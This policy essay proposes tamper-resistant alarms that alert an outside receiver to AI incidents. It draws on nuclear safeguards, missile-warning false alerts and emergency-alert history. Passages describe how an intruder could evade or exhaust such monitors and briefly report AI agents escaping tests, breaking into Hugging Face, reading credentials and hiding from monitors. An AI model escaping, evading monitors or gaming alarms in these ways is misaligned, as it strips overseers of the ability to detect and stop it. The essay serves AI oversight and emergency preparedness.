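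The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes an electronic seal that sends a pulse of light through a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the seal records when and for how long. Fine wires line the housing to detect drilling, and opening the housing erases the keys. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers the erasure. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency verified more than 17,000 seals of various kinds in 2021.

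The Sandia monitors partly solve the problem of the missing signature. After detecting tampering, a monitor destroys its keys and switches to a default key that the inspectorate recognises. The inspectorate then receives a sign of tampering instead of no message at all, unless someone also blocks the message.

Larger unattended systems have a tamper-indicating cabinet, backup power and cryptographic protection for their data. Before installing a system, the agency tests it for at least 90 days, about as long as it must run between inspectors' visits. Every night, the agency's data centre collects "state of health" data from the systems connected to it. These data can include battery levels, faults and signs of tampering. By 2010, 233 systems were sending data remotely. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* attributes the rapid growth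 of this practice to the time and money it saves inspectors.

The agency also installs radiation detectors alongside its cameras, because cameras show movement but not radiation (IAEA Bulletin, 2016). Where nuclear material is hard to reach, inspectors often rely on two devices, so that no single fault or trick should defeat both.

One instrument in the handbook is an especially good model for an AI alarm. It checks whether uranium gas flowing through a pipe is low-enriched and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. It sends an alarm if it cannot confirm low enrichment or if it develops a fault. An AI alarm could likewise go off whenever it failed to confirm that a machine was offline, rather than only when it detected a connection, so a broken sensor would also cause an alert.

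Some of the equipment belongs to the plant's operator, including a network of 142 neutron detectors that tracks plutonium powder. The IAEA shares the use of this network and takes extra measures to authenticate its readings. An AI receiver could use a developer's power meters in the same way if it could authenticate the readings at the meter, which would be cheaper than installing a second set.

The nuclear system is much too slow to copy directly. Technicians normally review state-of-health data daily but may take up to three working days, and weeks can pass between inspectors' reviews of the main measurements. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for only about four days. The IAEA works under agreements with governments and can send inspectors to a site. An AI receiver would need similar rights to install a device and to investigate if it stopped reporting.

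### Who should hold the keys

The Sandia monitors went through four versions, and most of the changes made the keys harder to steal or replace. In the first, the monitor and the inspectorate shared secret keys, which staff loaded by hand. Anyone who stole a copy could forge messages. In the second, the monitor generated its own signing keys and never released the private one. But it sent the public key over the operator's network when it first connected, so the operator could have substituted a different public key and forged every later message, although the encryption made this harder.

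The third version closes that gap by having the inspectorate sign the monitor's public key at a secure site before installation. The inspectorate's computers then accept only keys with that signature. The fourth version creates temporary encryption keys, so someone who later steals the monitor's permanent key still cannot read recordings of old messages.

An AI alarm could start with the third version's approach and give each key to a different holder:

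| Key | Suggested holder | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm's signing key | The alarm alone | Forge alerts and all-clears from that alarm |
| Key that approves new alarms | The receiver, on a computer kept offline | Register a fake alarm |
| Key that approves software updates | Several organisations, any three of five | Nothing with one share; replace the alarm's software with three |
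| Keys to detailed logs | The developer, with a backup split among outsiders | Read confidential records |

The developer holds neither of the first two keys, so an intruder who takes over its administrators' accounts cannot forge an all-clear from the alarm. Without the split backup, the developer's failure might leave investigators with a complete log that nobody can decrypt.

Shared approval suits software updates, which can wait, but not the alerts themselves, because absent keyholders could delay a warning.

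The developer has to trust the alarm as well, since a sealed box beside its most valuable systems could contain a hidden transmitter. Coram and colleagues note that simple electronics are easier to inspect and an inspectorate could take some monitors apart to check that they match the design. A developer could do the same with alarms chosen at random from a batch.

### What an alert has to reveal

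An alert needs only the rule number, machine number and time suggested earlier, plus the alarm's identity, the counter and the log's latest fingerprint. None of these exposes model weights, users' questions or the developer's research.

Leaving out exact readings also makes the alarm harder to evade. The IAEA withholds some measurements from plant operators because an operator who knew an instrument's errors could hide small diversions of nuclear material within them. Similarly, an intruder who could see an AI alarm's exact readings could learn how much data to move without setting it off.

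Investigators will later need more detail than the alert contains. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the information that belongs in an incident report from the information that developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it. Activity logs can help explain why an agent acted as it did, but they may contain private data.

*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a way to release only part of a log. Each entry is encrypted with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot read the rest. However, this protection depends on the operator's cooperation. A court order or theft that exposed a batch's main key would make every entry in that batch readable.

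Fingerprints can also leak information if an entry is short and predictable. An outsider could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

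## False alarms and how to confirm an alert

A valid signature shows which alarm sent an alert, but the alert may still be false. If real incidents are rare, even a very good detector will produce mostly false alerts, because most days have no incident and the detector can make a mistake on any of them.

### One detector

Suppose an AI developer has one real incident in ten years. A detector catches 95% of incidents and wrongly goes off on 0.1% of the days when nothing has happened. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so the receiver can expect:

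- true alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alerts: 3,649 × 0.001 ≈ 3.65

The chance that a given alert is true is therefore 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 3.65), or about 21%. It can be this low even though the detector stays silent on 99.9% of quiet days, because that figure doesn't measure how many alerts are true.

The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on how often incidents happen. If there were one incident a year, 72% of the same detector's alerts would be true. If there were one a century, only 2.5% would be. Nobody knows the rate for AI developers. Agents escaped from tests several times in 2026, but the capture of a whole company is presumably much rarer.

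An alert that is probably false can still be useful. Before it arrived, the chance of an incident that day was one in 3,650, so the alert raises the estimate about 750-fold. That justifies a phone call at any hour, but probably not switching off a data centre.

### Several detectors

A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms if its mistakes have unrelated causes. If the receiver acts only when both detectors go off on the same day, it catches 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of incidents, and both give a false alarm on only one in a million days without an incident. With three such detectors, a receiver that acts when at least two go off on the same day catches 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3% of incidents.

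| Rule for acting | Incidents caught | False alerts in ten years | Chance an alert is true | Same, if 10% of false alarms have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 3.65 | 21% | 21% |
| Either of two | 99.8% | 7.3 | 12% | 13% |
| Both of two | 90% | 0.004 | 99.6% | 71% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.011 | 98.9% | 73% |

Common-cause failures weaken the case for all these combinations. The last column assumes that one in ten of each detector's false alarms comes from an event that sets them all off, such as an unannounced network repair. Agreement between detectors is then much weaker evidence of a real incident. Detectors can also share blind spots, such as slow data transfers that stay below every traffic limit.

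The calculation also assumes that both detectors react on the same day. But one may react days after the other, so the receiver should keep the first alert open for a while, even though a longer wait makes it more likely that two false alarms will coincide.

### Why rescuers can tolerate false alerts

Rescue services deal with a far higher rate of false alarms. *Preventing False Alerts*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, reports that 98% of digital distress beacon activations are false alarms. *False Alerts and SARSAT Outreach Analysis* (Gedney, 2021) explains that rescue centres must still treat every activation as a real emergency at first.

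Rescuers can resolve most false alarms with one phone call because a beacon's registration gives the owner's contact details. It also describes the boat or aircraft. With older analogue beacons, rescuers had no simple way to check an alert, so they had to launch a search almost every time. Unregistered digital beacons cause a similar problem, because a crew may set out knowing only a position and cannot respond to another emergency in the meantime.

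Some types of beacon cause far more false alerts than others. NOAA (2020) reports that aircraft beacons made up 18% of US registrations in 2019 but caused 60% of false alerts, while personal beacons made up 42% and caused 10%. On average, a registered aircraft beacon therefore caused about 14 times as many false alerts as a personal one. For ship beacons, mishandling caused 672 of the 1,064 false activations with a known reason. A receiver of AI incident alerts could keep similar statistics to identify which instruments need repair and which developers need better training.

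More sensitive equipment can increase false alarms. ICAO's *Cospas Sarsat False Alerts* (2022) notes that near-instant worldwide satellite coverage has also led rescuers to detect more accidental activations.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

US commanders checked missile alerts by comparing separate sensors, because a phone call to the owner cannot settle whether an attack is under way. On November 9, 1979, a software test put a simulated Soviet attack on the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of that night by Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. In his account, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president,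 the aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD had launched ten fighters in response to the alert.

The false warnings of June 1980 came from a message meant to show that the communication lines worked. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how NORAD continuously sent this message to other command posts. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, a faulty chip in the equipment that composed the messages changed some of the zeros to 2s. The display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The command's crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

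Within minutes, staff at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the numbers differed between command posts and didn't follow the pattern of a real attack. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and the radars track the missile itself, so a single natural event is unlikely to cause false detections in both. The command posts also received some of the sensor data directly, without NORAD's processing.

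Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the line-check message to report only the state of the line. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning should be compared with the direct sensor data before crews were alerted.

A fault could also turn an AI alarm's heartbeat into a false alert. Encryption can make heartbeats and alerts look alike to an intruder, but their contents should differ enough that one wrong digit cannot turn one into the other. A signature would not have caught the 1980 fault if NORAD had added it after the faulty equipment composed the message. The receiver also needs readings sent directly from a second instrument, not through the same computer.

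Hart and Goldwater concluded that the false alerts had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people judged the data at every step. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said the alerts had nearly caused an international crisis. The National Security Archive also cites Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, who argues that commanders might have reacted more strongly if the alerts had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. The senators also asked whether staff could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion.

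### Withdrawing a false alarm

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile. A supervisor had begun a surprise drill with a recording that included both "exercise" and "This is not a drill." The employee at the alert terminal later said he had believed the threat was real. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), McGinnis, an official at the FCC, the US communications regulator, testified that nobody else on duty had made that mistake. A rule requiring a second person's approval would therefore have prevented the alert.

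The agency sent the alert at 8:07 a.m. and confirmed with the US military at 8:10 that nobody had launched a missile, according to the FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018). At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not notify the people who had already received it. Its phone lines were congested from 8:13. It posted a denial on social media at 8:20, but did not send a correction to phones, televisions and radios until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

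The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by a federal inspector general, explains that the agency's officials knew they could send a correction without permission. They called FEMA, the federal emergency agency, for advice on which type of message to send, but nobody answered their first call, at 8:26. FEMA's system had authenticated and delivered the false alert as designed, because it came from an authorised sender.

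An AI receiver should write its message for withdrawing a false alert in advance, and send any withdrawal over the same routes as the original alert. Two people at the receiver should have to approve a withdrawal, because an intruder would have good reason to fake one. Requiring two people to approve the first alert would defeat the purpose of an automatic alarm, but two-person approval would make sense for any later warning to the public.

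### Whether people stop responding

Research is mixed on whether people ignore an alarm that keeps proving false. Much of it concerns US tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false alarms, a rate close to the 79% in the one-detector example.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States using tornado records from 1986 to 2004. When an area's share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They estimated that false alarms caused about as many casualties as longer warning times prevented, so forecasters could not save lives just by warning more readily. The study had no data on what people did when a warning came, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

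In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. If the study measured the false-alarm ratio in percentage points, as its figures suggest, a ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering compared with doing nothing. However, people had little idea how common false alarms were in their county, so it is harder to explain why those alarms would change their behaviour. The researchers urged significant caution in interpreting the result.

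Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. But the average share was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants it was 100%, so the sample contained few people accustomed to accurate warnings, which would make an effect harder to detect.

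A controlled experiment can rule out differences between places. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. For one group, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and for another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group trusted the warnings less and followed them less often, though the effect was moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both findings can be true if people lose trust more easily than they gain it.

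Hospitals provide the clearest example of how false alarms can affect professionals who receive alerts. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false. Intensive-care nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and sometimes ignored them or switched them off. US health authorities have attributed deaths to this alarm fatigue.

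An AI receiver could keep its workload far lower. If it watched 50 developers like the one in the example, each with one detector, it would get about 18 false alerts and five true ones a year. Staff could investigate all of these carefully, but not if developers forwarded every suspicious log entry. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden of checking alerts may grow as AI systems and their monitors expand. After a false alarm, the receiver should explain what happened to everyone involved, because openness can reduce scepticism about later warnings, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023).

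### Graded alerts

The receiver does not have to choose between ignoring an alert and declaring an emergency. It can use a low threshold for asking questions and a higher one for mobilising people. A step is worth taking when

chance the alert is true × harm prevented > chance it is false × cost of acting needlessly

If an alert has a 21% chance of being real, acting on it is justified only when the harm this could prevent is at least about four times the harm of acting needlessly. A phone call easily meets this threshold, but shutting down a service that hospitals use might not.

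The US missile-warning system had three levels of conference. Duty officers first discussed unusual data in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and could order steps to protect aircraft. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 3,850 conferences at the first level, 147 of them about possible threats to North America, and none at the third. Hart and Goldwater count four at the second level, and GAO counts five because it includes the one on June 6, 1980.

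An AI receiver with two independent detectors could send a query when either goes off and mobilise when both do. In the example, 99.8% of incidents would lead to at least a query, and there would be about seven needless queries in ten years. Both detectors would go off in 90% of incidents, triggering mobilisation directly. In another 9.5% or so, only one would go off, and the outcome would depend on how well staff followed up the query.

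The levels below are illustrations, as is the time limit.

| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One detector goes off, or the heartbeat stops | Check other instruments and ask for an explanation |
| Precaution | After 30 minutes, nobody has shown that the cause is harmless | Take steps that are easy to undo, such as copying logs and warning likely targets |
| Mobilisation | A second, independent source confirms the incident | Call in the people who can contain it |

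The middle level keeps an unanswered query from being forgotten. A 30-minute limit would probably have left time to act on July 19 before OpenAI's agents read the stored credentials. Some triggers, such as the use of a decoy key, could skip the first level. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI organisations have no standard way to classify incidents, so a receiver serving several developers would have to set its own levels.

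### Deliberate false alarms

An intruder inside the developer's network could exhaust a receiver's staff without forging anything, by briefly connecting an offline machine to the internet again and again. The alarm would accurately report each connection. Fifty such alerts in a year would reduce the share of one detector's alerts that signal a real incident from 21% to about 0.2%. The intruder could then wait for the staff to mute the detector before starting the real attack.

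If a receiver mobilises only when its two detectors agree, muting one that an intruder is setting off constantly would be a serious mistake, because the receiver would then not mobilise for any incident. If staff leave the noisy detector on, mobilisation depends entirely on the other, which still catches 95% of incidents, although only about 21% of its alerts are true.

Staff can group repeated alerts into one case and keep it open until they find the cause. They should treat an unexplained burst of alerts as a possible incident, because somebody with access may be causing it. A separate queue for each developer would keep a flood of alerts about one from hiding a real alert about another.

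A company could also raise a false alarm to harm a competitor. For example, a cloud company that sells its own AI models could report a firewall problem at a rival's machines to try to interrupt a training run. The two sources needed for mobilisation should therefore belong to different organisations, preferably ones that do not compete with the developer. The receiver should also keep unconfirmed alerts confidential, because a leak could damage a company even if the receiver took no action.

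Penalties could discourage deliberate abuse. Owners of distress beacons can face fines for false alerts, especially if the beacon was unregistered and rescuers went out. For an AI alarm, it would be better to penalize only deliberate or reckless false alerts, because fining honest mistakes would give companies a reason to make their detectors less sensitive.

### Confirming an alert without relying on the developer

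Beacon owners can usually be trusted when they say they set off the beacon by accident. An AI developer's all-clear is weaker evidence, because the developer may be compromised, unaware of the incident or unwilling to admit it.

Suppose, in the same example, that the developer gives an all-clear after 99% of false alarms, but also after half of real incidents. Its all-clear then lowers the chance that an alert is true from 21% to about 12%. If an intruder answers the developer's phones and gives an all-clear in every real incident, the chance stays at 21%. If an independent detector with the same accuracy as the first shows nothing unusual, the chance falls much further, to about 1%.

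The receiver should still call the developer, which may be the only party able to explain a strange test. But it should make the call as part of a wider check:

1. Save the available records before anyone at the developer learns of the alert, in case an intruder is reading its messages.
2. Check an instrument that the developer does not control.
3. Ask the cloud company and any apparent victim what their own records show.
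4. Call at least two people at the developer, using numbers stored in advance, and ask for an explanation that outsiders can verify.

If the developer says a planned test caused the alert, for example, the receiver can check whether someone outside the company approved a booking for the test before the alert. A booking that appears only afterwards should not be enough to close the case.

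## Who receives the alert and what they can do

Someone outside the developer has to confirm each alert, which takes several phone calls, possibly in the middle of the night. No organisation appears to have this job for AI yet.

### What the job requires

Staffing one seat around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for holidays, illness and training. But a receiver watching 50 developers like the one in the false-alarm example would get only about 23 alerts a year, or one every 16 days. Staff who did nothing else would soon be out of practice, so it makes more sense to give the job to a centre that is already staffed around the clock.

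The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works roughly this way. Nuclear plants report events to an operations officer at its headquarters, and the NRC says the vast majority of those reports do not require it to activate its incident response programme.

The duty officer does not have to be an AI researcher, but needs a specialist on call who can judge, for example, whether a port sweep is a normal part of a test. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some employees worry about a new model but do not know whom to contact. A desk that handles automatic alerts could also take calls from employees like these.

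The receiver also needs tested phone numbers for duty engineers at cloud companies, the authority to ask them for help, and secure storage for confidential data such as the register of offline machines. All of this depends on a plan agreed in advance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies and governments develop joint emergency procedures for threats that get past the companies' own controls. The plan should name the person who may ask a cloud company to cut off a machine, because a duty officer who has to find a minister in the middle of the night will probably act too late.

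### Choosing a receiver

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| National agency | Legal powers, or quick access to someone who has them | Companies may fear that every alert will lead to punishment |
| AI security institute | Staff who test advanced models and can interpret odd behaviour | Often no power to give orders |
| National cyber response team | Experience of urgent break-ins and contacts at network companies | Less experience of AI systems that misbehave without an intruder |
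| Industry exchange | Technical knowledge from many companies | Members compete with one another and cannot compel anyone to act |
| Insurer or auditor | A contract can give it the right to install and inspect an alarm | The developer pays for it, and the contract may end in insolvency |
| International body | Contacts in several countries | Governments would have to create it and agree on its powers |
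| Several at once | One can act if another fails | Each may assume that another is acting |

A national cyber response team is probably best placed to receive the alert first, with an AI security institute on call. In Britain the two already work together, since the NCSC helped review the network on which AISI tested OpenAI's models. AISI understands the models, but Perez notes that the UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so AISI would have to rely on another body's powers or on a contract.

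The other candidates suit slower work. SAFE, an industry exchange, would give members four business days to file a first report. Auditors normally review a company on a schedule, though they could check that the alarm is still connected. An insurer could make the alarm a condition of cover, but might have a financial reason to dispute what an alert means. International contacts matter when an incident crosses a border, and Wasil and colleagues recommend setting up channels for urgent messages between governments.

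Sending every alert to two receivers protects against one of them failing, but each may assume the other will respond. One should therefore take the lead, and the other should take over if the first has not acknowledged an alert within, say, five minutes.

### The nuclear regulator's data link

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a useful precedent because it has a standing data connection to the plants it regulates. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC got its readings by telephone. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Data System*, this took too long and introduced errors, which diverted experts from the real problems. The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), first installed in 1991 and 1992, sends the readings directly from the plant's computer.

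1. The plant's operator declares an emergency at the level of "alert" or higher.
2. The operator activates the link as soon as possible, and within an hour of the declaration.
3. The plant's computer asks to connect over an encrypted internet link. If it gets no answer, it tries again every minute, and after five minutes staff contact the NRC.
4. The NRC's computer accepts the request and tells the plant's computer to start.
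5. The plant's computer sends readings every 15 seconds, each with a label showing whether the value is reliable.

The readings cover the reactor core and its coolant, the containment building, any release of radioactivity, and the weather, which determines where a release would go. If the NRC's headquarters system fails, the connection switches automatically to a backup centre. The agency tests the link with every operating plant each quarter, and nearby states can ask to see the same data.

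Everything after the second step can run automatically, but a person has to start the link. The one-hour limit comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and it runs from the operator's own declaration. According to the NRC's guide, the agency cannot open the connection itself and "will never initiate a link".

This is a reasonable arrangement for a reactor, where trained staff watch the instruments and usually know when something is wrong. It would fail if an AI developer was unaware of an incident or an intruder was responding on its behalf, because nobody would declare an emergency. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of June 27 and let the test continue, so under the nuclear system the link would have stayed off.

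The link also depends on the plant's equipment. In *Emergency Response Data System* (1989), a letter inviting operators to join, the NRC explained that the feed would be only as reliable as the computers already supplying the plant's own emergency centres. The agency did not require backup equipment or any readings from before activation, and staff still had to keep a telephone line open. Operators must now report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency or communicate about it within eight hours, which is far longer than an AI receiver should wait.

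Human activation spares the receiver a constant stream of routine data. It also prevents an intruder at the NRC from using the link to start collecting data from a plant, because the agency cannot open the link itself. An AI link could keep this protection while having an outside instrument, rather than a person, start the transmission. The instrument could also store the previous hour's readings and send them first, since they might show how the incident began.

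In an emergency, the operator continues to run the plant. The NRC mainly monitors the operator and makes sure it recommends the right protective measures to local authorities. Whoever receives an AI alert may have no competent operator left to monitor, so they need clearer rules about when to intervene.

### Deciding how serious an incident is

Nuclear emergency plans must contain a standard scheme for classifying emergencies, but AI has no equivalent. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' safety frameworks.

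Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. A reviewer applies them in order.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard it |
| 2 | Does the law exclude this type of incident, for example military use? | If so, discard it |
| 3 | Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm |
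| 4 | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | What harm has occurred, and how severe is it? | Severe harm can justify escalation |
| 6 | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? | If so, severe harm leads to escalation |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Supports escalation |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a flaw that affects other systems or countries? | If so, send an alert |

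"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, and "alert" means that they should share information or offer help. "Discard" means only that no international response is needed, so a discarded incident can still be a national emergency.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. They escalated five, classed two as alerts and discarded three. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It was weaker on harm that builds up. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but the pattern looked severe only when the researchers assessed the images together. Even then, no single type of harm rose above the middle of the severity scale, and the scale cannot combine moderate harms of different kinds.

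Two of the discarded cases are more relevant to an alarm. In one, Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the other, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The framework discarded that case because AI had not caused the shooting, although the missing alert was the main problem.

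An emergency desk should therefore ask the third question first. When someone is copying a model's weights, the duty officer may not know for hours whether the thief is a person or an AI agent, and waiting to find out would use up the time left to stop the copying.

The test is useful for finding gaps, but it does not show how well the criteria would work for staff on a night shift. The same team wrote and applied the criteria, and other assessors might have reached different results. The incidents were already documented, so the test could not show whether a receiver would hear of them in time.

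Numerical thresholds would be easier to apply. The researchers cite European rules for financial companies, which include criteria such as the number of clients affected, whether a disruption lasts more than 24 hours, and whether it reaches at least two EU countries. An AI receiver could use similar figures after an alert, but should not wait 24 hours before asking for help.

### Plans that start after detection

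Some of the most detailed response plans assume that someone has already noticed the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* explicitly excludes detection and verification. It recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as AI agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, it recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

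A receiver may not know at first whether it is facing an accident or a hostile system. Disconnecting the affected machines is a sensible first step in either case, because it limits an accident and removes one of the things a hostile system needs. The receiver should not reconnect them just because the visible activity has stopped, since the paper warns that a contained system could have left dormant copies elsewhere.

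China's plans cover monitoring, but they rely on the company that provides the AI service. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines with four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. The guidelines recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. If the provider has failed, that monitoring may have stopped.

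Wasil and colleagues pay more attention to detection. Besides the hotline, they propose placing government inspectors inside AI companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants, and deciding in advance which events would activate an emergency plan. A resident inspector could notice when staff lose control of their own systems, but would need a phone and login that do not depend on the company.

### Powers to stop a system

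Few governments could order a running AI system to stop. Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and other AI governance documents that Perez examined contained a binding requirement of any kind to stop a system or service. Korea's law goes furthest in an emergency. It lets any central government agency require companies to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, unless the companies have good cause to refuse. In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but no public authority has the power to press the stop button that the AI Act requires.

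The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would create such a power in the United States.

| Part of the bill | Provision |
|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those developed with computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Incidents covered | Interference with a shutdown; hiding from a monitor; pursuing unintended goals; or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
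| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the company must do | Take the ordered action, preserve the model weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The order could restrict some users, slow the system or shut it down, and should be proportionate to the incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3.

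The bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill's definition would also exclude the theft of model weights by a human intruder, unless the AI system itself misbehaved.

A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, orders under the bill would go mainly to developers.

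### When the developer cannot obey

An order to the developer works well in some kinds of failure and hardly at all in others.

| Developer's condition | Likely effect of an order | Who else could act |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The order tells competent staff about the problem | Usually nobody else needs to |
| Unwilling | Large daily fines give the company a reason to comply | The cloud operator, if it refuses |
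| Compromised | An intruder can ignore the order or falsely confirm compliance | The cloud operator |
| Offline or destroyed | Nobody may receive the order, while copies run elsewhere | Cloud operators and deployers |
| Insolvent | No staff remain to carry it out, and fines mean little | The cloud operator or whoever manages the insolvency |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify compliance through measures such as inspections or machine data. These checks could expose a false confirmation, but the intruder would have control until they did.

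The bill might directly cover a cloud company that sells access to another developer's model if the company earned at least $500 million from that model, but it probably would not cover one that only rents out computers. Perez proposes filling this gap with emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

A cloud operator can act without the developer's passwords. It can block a machine's network connections, suspend the accounts that control it, copy its memory and disks, and turn it off. It should normally take these steps in that order, because blocking the network stops data from leaving and keeps the evidence, while turning off the machine erases whatever was only in memory.

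These steps do not stop copies already running elsewhere. They are also unavailable if the developer owns its data centre. A network carrier could still cut the building's connection, but that might take down every service the company runs.

Stopping an AI system takes technical means as well as legal authority. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 AI incidents. In 632 of them, nobody stopped the system because either the legal authority or the technology to do so was missing. The authority was missing in 506 of those. But the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases involving systems that acted autonomously. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, so this is limited evidence about AI developers. It still suggests that governments should test a shutdown before relying on the power to order one.

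### Overreach, leaks and mistaken shutdowns

Governments could misuse the power to stop AI systems. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez reports that the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic said comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. It fully restored access on July 1.

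A narrower emergency power would reduce this risk. A receiver could be allowed to isolate named machines for four hours, with written reasons and an independent review afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act offers weaker protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to court, but even a week without a widely used model could do considerable damage.

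TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. The bill would direct the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether customers could move to a backup or an earlier version. An operator can often avoid this problem by isolating the training machines and leaving the computers that serve customers connected.

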